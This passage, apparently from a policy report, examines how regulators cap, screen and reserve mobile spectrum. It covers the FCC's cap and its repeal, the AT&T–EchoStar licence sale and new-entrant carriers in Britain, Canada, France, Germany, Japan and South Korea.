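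The practical arguments for a fixed limit were stronger. A company could check in advance whether a purchase was legal, which saved both sides a lengthy review, and small carriers could not afford long legal battles. Bidders in an auction also need to know the limit beforehand. If the FCC judged each winner afterwards and found that one held too much, it might have to run the auction again. A cap also covered purchases of minority stakes, which the agency had no power to review as licence transfers.

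The FCC considered lifting the cap only in markets with some minimum number of carriers, such as five. It worried that this rule would allow the first merger in each market but block later ones, so carriers would rush to merge before their rivals did.

Opponents said that 45 MHz was too little for third-generation (3G) networks. The FCC answered that few carriers were close to the limit, it had received only a handful of requests for exemptions, and it would soon release more spectrum. But it raised the cap to 55 MHz in rural areas, where few networks could survive anyway, so a large holding was unlikely to keep out a competitor. This let a cellular company with 25 MHz combine with the holder of a 30 MHz PCS licence.

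### Repeal and the mergers that followed

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth* (2001) called the cap "a drastic regulatory remedy that continues to search for a corresponding competitive ill". In October 2001 the Bush administration asked for immediate repeal. Nancy Victory, an assistant secretary of commerce, argued that competition was already vigorous and that other safeguards existed against harmful mergers (quoted in Gregson, *Bush administration calls for spectrum cap repeal*). On 8 November the FCC announced that it would immediately raise the cap to 55 MHz everywhere and abolish it on 1 January 2003. The vote was three to one, with Commissioner Michael Copps dissenting.

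The majority had good evidence that the market had changed. According to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002), three quarters of Americans lived in a county with at least five carriers by the end of 2000. Mobile prices fell 12.3 per cent that year, while consumer prices overall rose 3.4 per cent. The cap had also started to constrain carriers. Nobel (2001), in *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap*, reported that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were at or near the 45 MHz limit in several markets.

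The FCC still regarded the shortage of spectrum as a significant barrier to entry in cities, and it thought mobile markets had many of the features that let companies keep prices high without an explicit agreement. But it concluded that competition was now strong enough for it to review deals case by case, which would let it consider each deal's circumstances and avoid blocking mergers that served the public.

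This reasoning has a gap, because competition had grown under the cap and falling prices in 2000 were weak evidence of what prices would do after a round of mergers. The FCC had made this point two years earlier, when it rejected falling prices and frequent switching by customers as reasons for repeal. More competitors had entered since then, but they could still buy one another.

eWeek's *Tipping the FCCs Cap* (2001) predicted that there would probably still be six national carriers without the spectrum cap. An analyst quoted by Gregson, in *FCC to dissolve spectrum cap by January 2003*, expected small deals at first and no "mega-mergers" until the cap had gone at the earliest. In October 2004 the FCC approved Cingular's $41 billion purchase of AT&T Wireless. The FCC required the merged company to scale back or forgo combined operations in 22 markets, according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC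 approves Cingular/AWS merger*, and the Justice Department required it to sell businesses in 13 markets. Sprint and Nextel merged the following year.

The FCC's later rule on spectrum holdings (Federal Register, 2014) describes the results. In 2003, six national carriers served 79 per cent of subscribers; by the end of 2013, there were four, serving 97 per cent. The combined share of the two largest, Verizon and AT&T, rose from 51 per cent in 2004 to 68 per cent in 2013.

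The cap's repeal probably made this consolidation easier, but it is hard to say by how much. A 55 MHz limit would not have prohibited a merger between two national carriers. They could have merged and sold spectrum in the markets where their combined holdings exceeded the limit, perhaps to a company that would have remained a competitor. The FCC would also have had to raise the limit as it released new bands and customers used more data. Some smaller carriers might have failed under any rule.

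### How the spectrum screen works

The FCC replaced the cap with a spectrum screen, a threshold that triggers closer review but does not forbid a purchase. The FCC's *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), an order approving a large sale of licences that May, shows how the current version works.

The FCC first decides which bands to count. According to the Federal Register, a band must be "suitable" for mobile service, which means that equipment can use it, the rules permit mobile use, and no other use prevents it. It must also be "available", meaning that the FCC is fairly certain it will meet those conditions soon. The threshold for review is about a third of the total counted, so counting more bands lets a carrier buy more spectrum before it reaches the threshold. RCR Wireless News' *Spectrum Hangover* reports that the threshold rose to 95 MHz when the FCC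 began to count the 700 MHz band. After the 2014 revision, the total was about 580 MHz and the threshold about 194 MHz. The total is now 1,123 MHz and the threshold 385 MHz, about twice what it was in 2014.

If a deal transfers customers as well as spectrum, the FCC checks how it would change the HHI in each local market. It looks more closely at markets where the HHI would rise by at least 100 points to above 2,800, or by at least 250 points to any level. It skips this test when a carrier buys only licences, because the purchase doesn't immediately change market shares.

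Next, the FCC works out how much spectrum the buyer would hold in each county. If the total is roughly a third or more of the usable spectrum, the agency analyzes the deal further. Alaska, Hawaii and the territories have less usable spectrum, so the threshold there is 250 MHz.

Since 2014 the FCC has applied a separate test to spectrum below 1 GHz. The main screen counts every megahertz equally, although low-band signals travel further. By 2014 Verizon and AT&T together held 73 per cent of low-band spectrum, while higher bands were spread more evenly. The FCC gives extra scrutiny to any purchase that would leave the buyer with at least a third (68 MHz) of the 204 MHz of low-band spectrum. If the buyer already had a third before the purchase, the public benefits must clearly outweigh the potential harms.

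Where a purchase crosses one of these thresholds, FCC staff examine the local market. They count the rival carriers and compare coverage, customers and spectrum. They assess whether rivals could still expand if the buyer raised its prices, or whether the purchase would leave those rivals short of spectrum or raise their costs. The companies must then show that the deal would benefit the public, and the FCC can attach conditions.

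### The screen in practice: AT&T and EchoStar

EchoStar, a satellite company, had been trying to build a fourth national network and was short of money. In August 2025 it agreed to sell AT&T all its licences in the 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz bands. The licences covered about 99 per cent of the population. AT&T would gain 10 to 40 MHz of low-band spectrum in the areas concerned and up to 40 MHz at 3.45 GHz.

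The FCC analysed the sale in 720 local market areas. AT&T would hold at most 405 MHz in any of them, and would cross the 385 MHz threshold in only 10, with less than 1 per cent of the population. The low-band test flagged 354 areas, home to about 65 per cent of Americans, where AT&T would hold a third or more of the low-band spectrum. Its average share in those areas would be 37 per cent, and its largest holding would be 110 MHz, against a threshold of 68 MHz. The stricter version of the test applied in 29 of the areas.

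The FCC still approved the purchase in every area, writing that its screens "are not a hard cap." Its reasons were much the same each time. T-Mobile and Verizon both had substantial low-band spectrum in all 354 areas. In 349 of them, both had wide 4G coverage and at least one had begun to offer 5G. In 317, both had significant market shares. The FCC concluded that AT&T's purchase was unlikely to prevent either rival from competing.

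The advocacy groups Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute, along with an association of rural carriers, objected that the country was losing a possible fourth network. The FCC replied that EchoStar had never been much of a competitor. It had about 1.2 per cent of the market, and in May 2025 only 1.3 million of its roughly 7 million subscribers were on its own network. The rest used AT&T's or T-Mobile's. EchoStar would continue to sell service over AT&T's network under better terms, so the FCC counted the same number of providers before and after the sale.

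The benefits were easier to see. The 3.45 GHz licences had been unused. AT&T leased them while the application was pending and activated them by changing software on equipment it already had. It reported that it had done this at nearly 23,000 sites and that download speeds for mobile customers had risen by as much as 80 per cent. That is AT&T's own figure and a maximum, so many customers may have gained less, but nobody contested that the idle spectrum was now in use. The 600 MHz licences will take longer to put into use. The FCC relaxed the deadlines for using them, but by less than AT&T had asked.

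The decision was reasonable on its own terms, and even the advocacy groups conceded that AT&T was a better buyer than Verizon or T-Mobile, which held more spectrum. But the analysis shows that the screen does little to preserve a fourth carrier. The FCC asked whether two strong rivals would remain in each area, and found that they would. When three companies hold nearly all the low-band spectrum, their average share is close to a third, so a large purchase by any of them will cross the one-third threshold in many places. The FCC noted that it had often approved such purchases before. A binding one-third cap would have forced AT&T to forgo or sell low-band licences in 354 areas, although it isn't clear that anyone other than Verizon or T-Mobile had the money and network to use them.

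### Caps that apply to one auction

The same sale involved a genuine cap, which had just expired. When the FCC auctioned the 100 MHz of spectrum at 3.45 GHz, it limited each company to 40 MHz in any area for four years after the auction closed, so at least three companies had to share the band wherever all of it was in use. The limit ended on 4 January 2026. AT&T had asked for an exemption but no longer needed one when the FCC ruled in May. The agency reported that AT&T would now hold up to 100 MHz at 3.45 GHz, so it would have the entire band in at least one area. A temporary cap gives other companies a chance to buy spectrum and time to build with it. If they haven't built a network by the time the cap expires, an established carrier can buy them out.

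Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has also set caps for particular auctions. In 2018, when it sold the country's first spectrum intended for 5G, it barred any carrier from ending up with more than 340 MHz in total, or 37 per cent of the spectrum it expected to be usable by 2020. A second limit of 255 MHz applied to spectrum that carriers could use immediately. EE, the largest holder, was already at that limit, so it could not bid for the 2.3 GHz spectrum on offer. O2, which had much less spectrum, bought all of it.

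The carrier Three went to court seeking a cap of 30 per cent instead of Ofcom's 37 per cent. BT, which owns EE, also sued, arguing that Ofcom's limits were too strict, and both lost. A 30 per cent cap would have required at least four spectrum holders, whereas 37 per cent required only three. Ofcom kept the 37 per cent cap for its 2021 auction, where it came to 416 MHz. Britain had four carriers throughout, so the caps limited the largest carriers without guaranteeing spectrum for the smallest.

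Under Ofcom's limits, unlike the American screen, bidders knew for certain before the auction how much spectrum they could buy. The limits didn't govern what carriers did with their licences afterwards, and any later trade or merger went through a separate review.

### Buying spectrum to keep it from rivals

All these rules assume that carriers might otherwise buy too much spectrum. That isn't obvious, because spectrum is expensive and a company loses money on any it leaves idle. An auction also normally gives a scarce resource to whoever can make the best use of it.

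Peter Cramton, Evan Kwerel, Gregory Rosston and Andrzej Skrzypacz explained in 2011 why an established carrier may outbid a newcomer for spectrum even when the newcomer would do more for customers, an outcome economists call foreclosure. The established carrier's bid reflects both what it could earn by using the spectrum and the profits it would protect by keeping the spectrum from a competitor. The newcomer's bid reflects only what it could earn.

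In the previous section's worked example, where each network costs 100, an existing carrier can gain by buying spectrum just to keep a competitor out. Suppose two carriers are operating and the government auctions a licence for a third. A newcomer would earn 400 from its customers and keep 300 after paying for its network, so it would bid up to 300. Its arrival would cut each existing carrier's earnings from 711 to 400, a loss of 311. Either existing carrier would therefore outbid the newcomer, even if it had no use for the spectrum.

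With three existing carriers, the newcomer would bid up to 156. Each of the three would lose 144 if the newcomer entered. Together they would lose 432, but no single carrier would pay enough to keep the newcomer out, and each would prefer that another carrier do so. The FCC mentioned this free-rider problem in 2001 when it explained its doubts about foreclosure. But if one of the three could also gain 20 by using the extra spectrum to relieve congestion, it would bid 164 and win.

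In that last case, most of the bid reflects the winner's wish to exclude a rival, but the winner still uses the spectrum. Opponents of the cap proposed, as an alternative, rules requiring carriers to use their licences, but this winner would comply with them.

A third carrier would raise consumer surplus by 378 and total surplus by 56, so a cap that prevents its foreclosure is worthwhile by either measure. A fourth would also help customers but slightly lower total surplus, so protecting it is worthwhile only if the regulator puts consumer surplus ahead of total surplus.

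Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the FCC, has argued that caps waste capacity. A carrier that reaches its limit has to build extra masts or let its network slow down, even if a weaker company nearby is barely using its licences. Customers then face higher prices or worse service. On this view, governments should release more spectrum and let companies trade it freely, because a rival that can always get more spectrum is very hard to shut out of the market.

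Releasing more spectrum would help, but it takes time. The FCC rejected a similar suggestion in 1999 because new spectrum would not arrive soon enough to restrain carriers. In 2014 it described the coming 600 MHz auction as the last big release of low-band spectrum for the foreseeable future, and it reserved some of the licences for carriers that held little low-band spectrum.

There is little direct evidence of foreclosure. In 2001 the FCC had no evidence that carriers were holding excess spectrum to deter entry, and said only that they might. By 2014 it thought the risk had grown. In the Federal Register, it followed advice from the Justice Department and listed high concentration, high profit margins, high barriers to entry and the uneven distribution of low-band spectrum as conditions that make foreclosure more likely. These conditions give reason to expect foreclosure but don't show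 that it has happened. A regulator would also struggle to observe it, since a carrier that bids to exclude a rival can always say it needs the capacity.

Evidence of waste is easier to find but also limited. For most of the time the American cap was in force, few carriers held as much spectrum as it allowed, so it can't have held them back much. That had begun to change by 2001, and the growth of mobile data would have made a 45 MHz limit very damaging within a few years if the FCC had never raised it. EchoStar's idle licences are the best recent evidence for Hazlett's side. The 3.45 GHz cap kept room in the band for other buyers, and EchoStar bought up to 40 MHz, but customers got nothing from that spectrum until AT&T leased it more than three years later.

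That delay came from giving a possible fourth carrier a chance. Whether the chance was worth the delay depends on how likely EchoStar was to succeed when it bought the licences. A cap does not improve those odds, because it stops the largest carriers from buying the spectrum but does not ensure that a capable newcomer will.

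## Reserving spectrum for new carriers

A set-aside goes further than a cap by reserving spectrum for newcomers that established carriers may not buy. In the earlier example, a carrier willing to pay 164, mostly to keep a rival out, beat a newcomer that could pay only 156. If the government had reserved the licence, the newcomer would have won it, perhaps for much less than 156 if nobody else qualified. A set-aside therefore avoids foreclosure, but the government usually gives up some revenue, and it takes a chance on a company that would have lost an open auction.

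### Design choices

A government can sometimes guarantee that a new carrier wins spectrum without reserving any, by offering more licences than there are established carriers and allowing each company only one. Britain offered five 3G licences in 2000, when it had four carriers. The Netherlands also offered five that year, but it already had five carriers, and they won all the licences.

A government that reserves spectrum for a new carrier has to decide how much. The carrier needs enough to run a competitive network, but it starts with no customers, so a large block may sit mostly idle for years. Britain reserved a quarter of its two-way 3G spectrum, and Canada reserved 40 of the 90 MHz in its main band in 2008.

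The rule on who qualifies for reserved spectrum has to exclude the established carriers without excluding everyone who could afford to compete with them. Canada's rule admitted any company with less than 10 per cent of national mobile revenue, which let in large cable companies. In the 1990s the United States set limits on revenue and assets, which kept out most companies with enough money to build a network. Small bidders can also be fronts for large ones. In 2015 the FCC refused small-business discounts to two bidders because DISH, a satellite company that EchoStar later acquired, effectively controlled them. The two bidders defaulted on some of their licences, and the FCC (2025) blames them for leaving that spectrum unused for nearly a decade. EchoStar has to cover any shortfall when the FCC resells the spectrum, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

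A company that buys reserved spectrum cheaply may plan to sell it to an established carrier at full price. Governments try to prevent this by banning such sales for several years or charging a penalty. A long ban discourages speculators, but it also leaves spectrum stuck with failed companies. Lenders may also be less willing to finance a network if they can't sell the licence to the highest bidder.

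Build-out deadlines require the winner to cover a certain share of the population by a certain date. The usual penalty for missing one is losing the licence. But revoking the licence also removes the competitor the regulator was trying to create, so the threat is less credible than it looks.

While a new carrier builds its network, its customers also need roaming, which lets their phones use another carrier's network where their own has no signal. Established carriers have little reason to offer roaming to a new rival on good terms, so governments often require it, usually for a limited period so that the new carrier still has to build its own network. Rules on sharing towers also help new carriers, since finding sites and getting planning permission can take years.

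### NextWave and the entrepreneurs' block

In 1993 Congress told the FCC to ensure that small businesses could take part in its auctions, so the FCC reserved two of the six PCS blocks, a third of the spectrum, for companies it called entrepreneurs. The larger of the two, the C block, had 30 MHz in each of 493 areas. *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services* (Musick 2005), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that bidders qualified if they had revenue below $125 million in each of the previous two years and assets below $500 million. Larger companies could still supply up to 85 per cent of a bidder's equity. Small businesses also received a 25 per cent discount, and the FCC let winners pay 90 per cent of their bids over ten years at a subsidised interest rate.

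The main C-block auction closed in May 1996 with bids of just over $10 billion. The unreserved A and B blocks, which had twice as much spectrum between them, had raised only about $7 billion a year earlier. C-block bidders had little experience of pricing such licences and may have been too optimistic. The instalment plan also encouraged them to overbid.

Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either 150 or 50, with equal chances. A bidder that has to pay in full will offer at most 100. A company that pays 10 per cent at the start, and has nothing else to lose, can keep the licence if it is worth 150 and default if it is worth 50. This company can bid up to about 136 before it expects to lose money, because at that price it either gains about 14 or loses its deposit of about 14. It would outbid a financially stronger company that intended to pay whatever happened. The FCC's rules made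 a defaulter liable for any shortfall when the licence was resold, plus a penalty, but a bankrupt company can't pay much of either.

The biggest winner, NextWave Personal Communications, bid $4.74 billion for 63 licences, more than nine times the assets an entrepreneur was allowed to have. According to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Nextwave Personal Communications, Inc. v. FCC*, NextWave paid its 10 per cent, but it and many other winners had trouble raising the rest. The FCC suspended instalments in March 1997 and offered the winners several options, including returning spectrum. In June 1998, on the last day to choose among them, NextWave filed for bankruptcy.

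A bankruptcy court let NextWave keep the licences and cut the price to $1.023 billion. An appeals court reversed this, reasoning that NextWave had won only because it offered to pay more than anyone else. The FCC cancelled the licences and in January 2001 took bids of $16 billion for them from several carriers, according to eWeek's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of NextWave*. Five months later another appeals court held that the FCC had no right to cancel them, and the Supreme Court agreed in January 2003. NextWave eventually collected more than $4 billion by selling licences to Cingular, Verizon and MetroPCS (RCR Wireless (2008)).

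To measure the damage, Musick multiplied each licence's spectrum by the number of people in its area. On this measure, 79 per cent of the C block, including NextWave's 41 per cent, went unused after the 1996 auctions, some of it for almost a decade. Musick cites estimates that customers lost nearly $40 billion as a result, through higher prices and less service. That figure depends heavily on how quickly other companies would have used the spectrum, but even a quarter of it would roughly equal what the auction was supposed to raise.

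The FCC responded by ending the instalment plan and offering many of the returned licences in smaller pieces when it resold them in 1999. None of the resold licences had been cancelled by the autumn of 2004. *Two-Steppin' With the FCC* (Fusco, 2000) reported that in 2000 the FCC opened part of the reserved blocks to all bidders and divided each available 30 MHz licence into three. But small companies still tended to sell their licences. Under the original rules they owed a penalty if they sold to a larger company within five years, and most licences had passed that point when Musick checked. By then larger companies held more than 40 per cent of the coverage from the 1999 sale and well over half of the F block, the smaller reserved block.

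At least one new carrier, MetroPCS, succeeded. Its predecessor had also gone through bankruptcy and kept its licences. MetroPCS built a low-cost network in several large cities and had about nine million customers when it combined with T-Mobile in 2013. It was very different from the independent small businesses that Congress had in mind, but it gave its customers another choice of carrier for more than a decade.

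### Britain's fifth carrier

Britain auctioned its 3G licences in the spring of 2000, at the peak of the boom in telecoms shares. Because there were five licences, at least one newcomer was certain to win. The government also reserved one of the two largest licences for a newcomer. *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, lists the results.

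| Licence | Winner | Paired spectrum | Price | Price per paired MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reserved) | TIW | 15 MHz | £4.385 billion | £292 million |
| B | Vodafone | 15 MHz | £5.964 billion | £398 million |
| C | BT | 10 MHz | £4.030 billion | £403 million |
| D | One2One | 10 MHz | £4.004 billion | £400 million |
| E | Orange | 10 MHz | £4.095 billion | £409 million |

A paired megahertz covers both sending and receiving, so licence A's 15 paired megahertz were 30 MHz by the American count. If licence A had sold for as much as licence B, the government would have received another £1.58 billion. That is £105 million for each paired megahertz reserved, or £53 million per megahertz by the American count. Licence A sold for 26 per cent less than licence B, and the difference was about 7 per cent of the £22.5 billion the auction raised.

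This calculation probably overstates the loss. Because licence A was reserved, Vodafone and BT had to compete for licence B, which kept its price high. In an open auction, each could have bought one large licence. The newcomer's guaranteed place had also helped to attract nine bidders from outside the market, whose bids pushed up the price of every licence. The National Audit Office concluded that the government had not maximised its revenue, but that offering five licences instead of four had attracted more bidders. Discounts in other auctions vary too much to support a general estimate. Musick found that small bidders paid 31 to 61 per cent less than others for comparable licences in the American F block, but only 14 or 15 per cent less in a 2001 auction that offered no instalment payments.

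The newcomer may not have needed the larger licence. Most of the potential entrants also bid extensively for the 10 MHz licences, and in Germany later that year all six winners accepted 10 MHz. The reserved licence's first owner, the Canadian company TIW, brought in the Hong Kong conglomerate Hutchison Whampoa, which with two partners bought TIW out by July at a price that valued the licence at about £6 billion. Much of the discount therefore went to TIW and not to the company that built the network.

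Other conditions were probably more useful to Hutchison. The government gave the newcomer's customers a right to roam on an existing network for the first seven years. One2One and Orange went to court over how the government had imposed the duty to provide roaming. They lost on appeal, but the government still excused them because Vodafone and BT Cellnet had accepted the duty and the newcomer needed only one network. Hutchison told the National Audit Office that the right to roam had given it confidence that it could enter quickly. In return, every winner had to cover 80 per cent of the population by 2007. No company could own two of the licences, so the established carriers couldn't simply buy the newcomer.

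Hutchison also had money and experience. It had founded Orange and sold it in 1999, and it raised £3.6 billion to build the new network, on top of what its shareholders had paid for the licence. It launched as Three in March 2003. Three lost money for years and remained the smallest carrier after Orange and T-Mobile merged in 2010, but it sold generous data plans and put competitive pressure on the other carriers.

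Three needed help again in 2013, when Ofcom auctioned 4G spectrum. Ofcom's main aims included keeping at least four national carriers with enough spectrum each, according to the National Audit Office's *4G radio spectrum auction lessons learned* (2015). It reserved some low-band spectrum for a fourth carrier, and Three bought it for £225 million. O2 paid more per megahertz, £550 million for twice as much spectrum in the same band, even though its licence came with a costly duty to cover rural areas. Three lasted as a separate carrier for 22 years, until its merger with Vodafone.

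### Canada's search for a fourth carrier

Canada had three national carriers in 2008, Rogers, Bell and Telus. The government reserved 40 MHz for newcomers in that year's auction, which raised C$4.25 billion in total. The established carriers could not buy the reserved licences for five years, and they had to offer roaming and share their towers. The government later said its goal was a fourth carrier in every region.

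Globalive paid C$442 million for spectrum and launched Wind Mobile in December 2009. Mobilicity paid C$243 million and launched the next year. Both sold cheap plans in large cities, and both struggled. They had few other sources of income, and Canada's limits on foreign ownership made it harder for them to raise money. Roaming was also expensive, because the government required the established carriers to offer it but did not cap the rates until 2014.

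By then Mobilicity had sought protection from its creditors. Telus had tried to buy it in 2013, before the five-year ban ended, but the government refused. Rogers bought it in 2015 and passed some of its spectrum to Wind as part of the deal. Rogers also acquired the reserved licences of Shaw, a cable company in western Canada that had paid C$190 million for them but decided not to build a network. The ban had kept this spectrum away from the large carriers for several years without creating a competitor.

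Videotron, the largest cable company in Quebec, did much better. It paid C$555 million, opened its own network in 2010 and sold mobile service to its television and internet customers. It concentrated on one province, where it already had shops, a well-known brand and cables that could carry traffic from its masts.

Wind survived by changing owners. Shaw returned to the mobile business in 2016 by buying Wind for C$1.6 billion, and renamed it Freedom Mobile. In 2021 Rogers, one of the three large carriers, agreed to buy Shaw for C$26 billion including debt, which would have given it control of the fourth carrier in Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia. To save the deal, Rogers and Shaw agreed to sell Freedom to Videotron for C$2.85 billion.

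Canada's Competition Bureau still objected. It argued that Freedom would be a weaker competitor without Shaw's cable network and the customers who bought both services. The Competition Tribunal rejected the case in December 2022, partly because of Videotron's record in Quebec, and the sale closed the following April. The industry minister also had to approve the transfer of Freedom's licences, and attached conditions. Videotron may not transfer the licences for ten years, had to spend C$150 million upgrading the network within two years, and promised plans about 20 per cent cheaper than those of the large carriers. It faces penalties of up to C$200 million if it breaks its promises.

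The 2008 set-aside therefore produced a fourth carrier for much of Canada, but this took fifteen years and several changes of ownership. The company that bought the carrier and kept it going had also won spectrum in the set-aside, which may be the best argument that the policy worked. A government judging the policy after seven years would have seen one regional success, one bankrupt carrier and a good deal of spectrum being transferred to Rogers.

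### Free's entry in France

France had trouble finding anyone to take its fourth 3G licence. The only applicant in 2007 was Iliad, which owned the broadband company Free, and the regulator rejected it because Iliad wanted to spread out the €619 million payment. The government then divided the spectrum into smaller lots and reserved one for a newcomer. Free won that lot at the end of 2009 for €240 million. It had to build its own network, but could roam on an established carrier's network once its own covered about a quarter of the population. It signed a roaming agreement with Orange.

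Free Mobile opened in January 2012 with a no-contract plan at €19.99 a month for unlimited calls and texts and 3 gigabytes of data, and a €2 plan for an hour of calls. Free sold them online, which avoided the cost of a large chain of shops. It could also advertise to the millions of households that already used its broadband. In 2011 French customers paid on average 17 per cent more than Americans for telecoms services, and by 2014 they paid 27 per cent less, according to the American Economic Association's *Fighting brands and mobile phone plans* (2022).

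In the months before Free opened, France's three established carriers had launched cheap online brands, Sosh, RED and B&You, which economists call fighting brands. Canada's large carriers used brands such as Chatr and Koodo in a similar way against Wind and its peers. In *Market Entry, Fighting Brands, and Tacit Collusion*, Bourreau, Sun and Verboven (2021) studied why the French carriers had not offered such plans earlier.

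A carrier that launches a cheap brand takes some customers from its rivals but also loses money when its own customers switch to it. A monopolist's decision not to launch one would be easy to explain, since all the switching would come from its own customers. Bourreau and colleagues estimated that each of the three French carriers would have gained from launching a cheap brand even before Free arrived, if the brand cost little enough to run, and that if it cost too much, none should have launched one afterwards either. They found no level of cost that would explain both why these brands didn't exist before 2011 and why they appeared as soon as Free was coming.

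The behaviour does make sense if the three had tacitly held back from launching cheap brands, each expecting that its own would provoke the others to launch theirs. Free's arrival made that restraint much less valuable, because customers could now get a cheap plan anyway. Bourreau and colleagues caution that this evidence is indirect and doesn't prove illegal conduct. But it fits the carriers' history, since the French competition authority fined them €534 million in 2005 for sharing information and agreeing to stabilise their market shares.

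In a January 2021 draft of the study, Bourreau and colleagues estimated how much customers gained between 2012 and 2014 from Free's entry. They modeled how people choose between plans, then calculated what would have happened without Free and without the fighting brands.

| Source of customers' gain | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Free's own plans | 51% | €2.3 billion |
| The fighting brands | 31% | €1.4 billion |
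| Lower prices on the established carriers' other plans | 18% | €0.8 billion |
| Total | 100% | €4.6 billion |

The total equals 7.7 per cent of the industry's sales. Most of the gain came from new kinds of plan, which a study that tracked only the price of existing plans would miss. Companies' profits fell by about €2.4 billion, so the combined gain to customers and companies was about €2.2 billion before subtracting the fixed costs of Free's network and the new brands. As in the earlier worked example, customers gained far more than society as a whole. If those fixed costs exceeded €2.2 billion over the three years, the net effect for that period was negative, though Free's network has kept running since.

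A newcomer that offered ordinary plans at slightly lower prices would probably have achieved much less. The result also depends on the three carriers having held back before Free entered, so a fourth carrier would have less to disrupt in a country that already had plenty of cheap plans. Free has lasted, and Iliad is now one of the companies trying to buy parts of SFR.

### A reserve for an existing carrier

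In its 600 MHz auction, which ended in 2017, the FCC used a reserve to strengthen a smaller carrier instead of bringing in a new one. Television stations sold spectrum back to the government, which sold it on to mobile carriers. The FCC reserved up to 30 MHz in each area for companies without much low-band spectrum. A national carrier generally qualified if it held less than 45 MHz of spectrum below 1 GHz in the area, which excluded Verizon and AT&T from most of the reserve.

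The FCC worried that qualified bidders might pay too little for their spectrum and leave others to fund the buyout of the television stations. The reserve therefore took effect only after the bidding had raised enough to cover the buyout costs. The agency also limited resale of the new licences for six years, according to the Federal Register.

T-Mobile spent about $8 billion and won 45 per cent of the spectrum sold, an average of 31 MHz across the country. It already had customers, shops and masts, and it began using the new band within months. By December 2019 it had a nationwide 5G network on 600 MHz. This spectrum gave it the rural and indoor coverage it had lacked, and probably did much to make it a full competitor to the two largest carriers.

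The reserve may have mattered less than this suggests. Verizon did not bid and AT&T spent less than $1 billion, so neither tried hard to take the spectrum, though they might have bid more if the FCC had offered them all of it. DISH bought $6.2 billion worth in the same auction. EchoStar agreed to sell those 600 MHz licences to AT&T in 2025, two years after the resale limits ended.

### Germany, Japan and South Korea

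More recent newcomers have had a harder time building networks, even with generous help. In Germany, the virtual operator 1&1 paid €1.07 billion for spectrum in a 2019 auction that had no set-aside. It promised 1,000 working sites by the end of 2022 but had only a handful by then. Its mobile network opened in December 2023, and it has relied on roaming, first with Telefónica and then with Vodafone. 1&1 did have revenue from the start, because it already had about 12 million mobile customers, whom it could move to its own network as the network grew. But a virtual operator that becomes a carrier adds less choice than an entirely new carrier would, because customers could already buy from it.

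In 2018, after comparing applications, Japan gave spectrum at 1.7 GHz to Rakuten, an online shopping company that was also a virtual operator. Rakuten opened its network in April 2020 with unlimited data for ¥2,980 a month, and filled gaps in coverage by roaming on the network of another carrier, KDDI. Its mobile business lost more than ¥400 billion in both 2021 and 2022. Rakuten had no low-band spectrum until the government assigned it a small block at 700 MHz in 2023, which helps to explain why it needed many masts. By 2025 it had around nine million subscribers and its losses were shrinking, but a company without another large, profitable business would probably have given up.

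South Korea's attempt failed before the new carrier launched. The government had taken back 28 GHz licences from the country's three carriers because they had built too few base stations, and it offered some of this spectrum to newcomers only. Stage X, a consortium led by a small virtual operator, secured it in January 2024 with a bid of 430 billion won, nearly six times the starting price. The government cancelled the award that July because the company had not raised the capital it had promised. The band was a poor basis for a new national network because its signals travel only a few hundred metres and barely enter buildings, and three large carriers had already decided it wasn't worth building in.

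As in the American C block, the bidder with the least money behind it, Stage X, bid far more than anyone expected. But the Korean government checked the company's finances within months and got the spectrum back, while the FCC spent years in court.

### Which newcomers lasted

| Company | Business in the country beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NextWave | None | Bankrupt; sold its licences |
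| Three (Britain) | None, but a wealthy parent | Merged after 22 years |
| Wind (Canada) | Small | Sold several times; now Videotron's Freedom |
| Mobilicity (Canada) | None | Insolvent; sold to Rogers |
| Shaw (Canada) | Large cable company | Never used its reserved licences; sold them to Rogers |
| Videotron (Canada) | Large cable company | Still operating |
| Free (France) | Large broadband company | Still operating |
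| 1&1 (Germany) | Large virtual operator | Still operating, with heavy use of roaming |
| Rakuten (Japan) | Online shopping and a virtual operator | Still operating after large losses |
| Stage X (South Korea) | Small virtual operator | Lost its award before opening |

The clearest difference is that the companies that lasted could pay for years of losses. Most had another business that provided cash and potential customers. The carrier Three started without British customers, but its owner, Hutchison, could fund it. Wind stayed open only because richer companies kept buying it. Money alone wasn't enough, though, since Shaw could have afforded to build a network in 2008 and chose not to.

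Every company in the table that opened a network had access to roaming. Canada's experience suggests that the price of roaming matters as much as the right to it, and that a government should settle the price before the auction. Usable spectrum mattered too. Three, T-Mobile and Rakuten all sought low-band spectrum after they started, so a single set-aside may not be enough to keep a carrier competitive.

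A low price for the licence seems to have mattered much less. Three paid £4.4 billion for its first licence, and 1&1 got no discount. Mobilicity paid a modest price and still failed. Building and running a network costs far more than a typical discount saves. Discounts also attract buyers who mainly want to resell the licence.

These are only ten companies, and their governments chose them in different ways, so the pattern could partly be luck. But it counts against the American approach of the 1990s, which limited how rich a bidder could be. A better eligibility rule would exclude the established carriers and require everyone else to show, before bidding, that they could pay in full and still afford to build a network.

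## Judging a merger that would cut four carriers to three

A single merger can eliminate a fourth carrier that a country spent years establishing. Competition authorities review such mergers in much the same order everywhere. They define the market, measure how concentrated it is, and estimate how much the merging carriers compete with each other. Then they ask whether the three remaining carriers might coordinate their prices, whether the merger would bring benefits that offset the harm, and what would happen without the merger.

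Suppose four carriers have 35, 30, 20 and 15 per cent of a country's customers, and the two smallest want to merge. Each charges €20 a month and spends €10 a month to serve one more customer.

### Market definition and concentration

In merger law, a market is a group of products whose price a single seller could profitably raise by 5 or 10 per cent. A company that controlled all of a country's mobile service could easily do this, because few people would give up their phones and rely on landlines and Wi-Fi. European authorities usually treat the market as national, since licences and tariffs are mostly national. American authorities also look at individual cities and regions, where carriers' coverage and market shares can differ a lot from their national levels.

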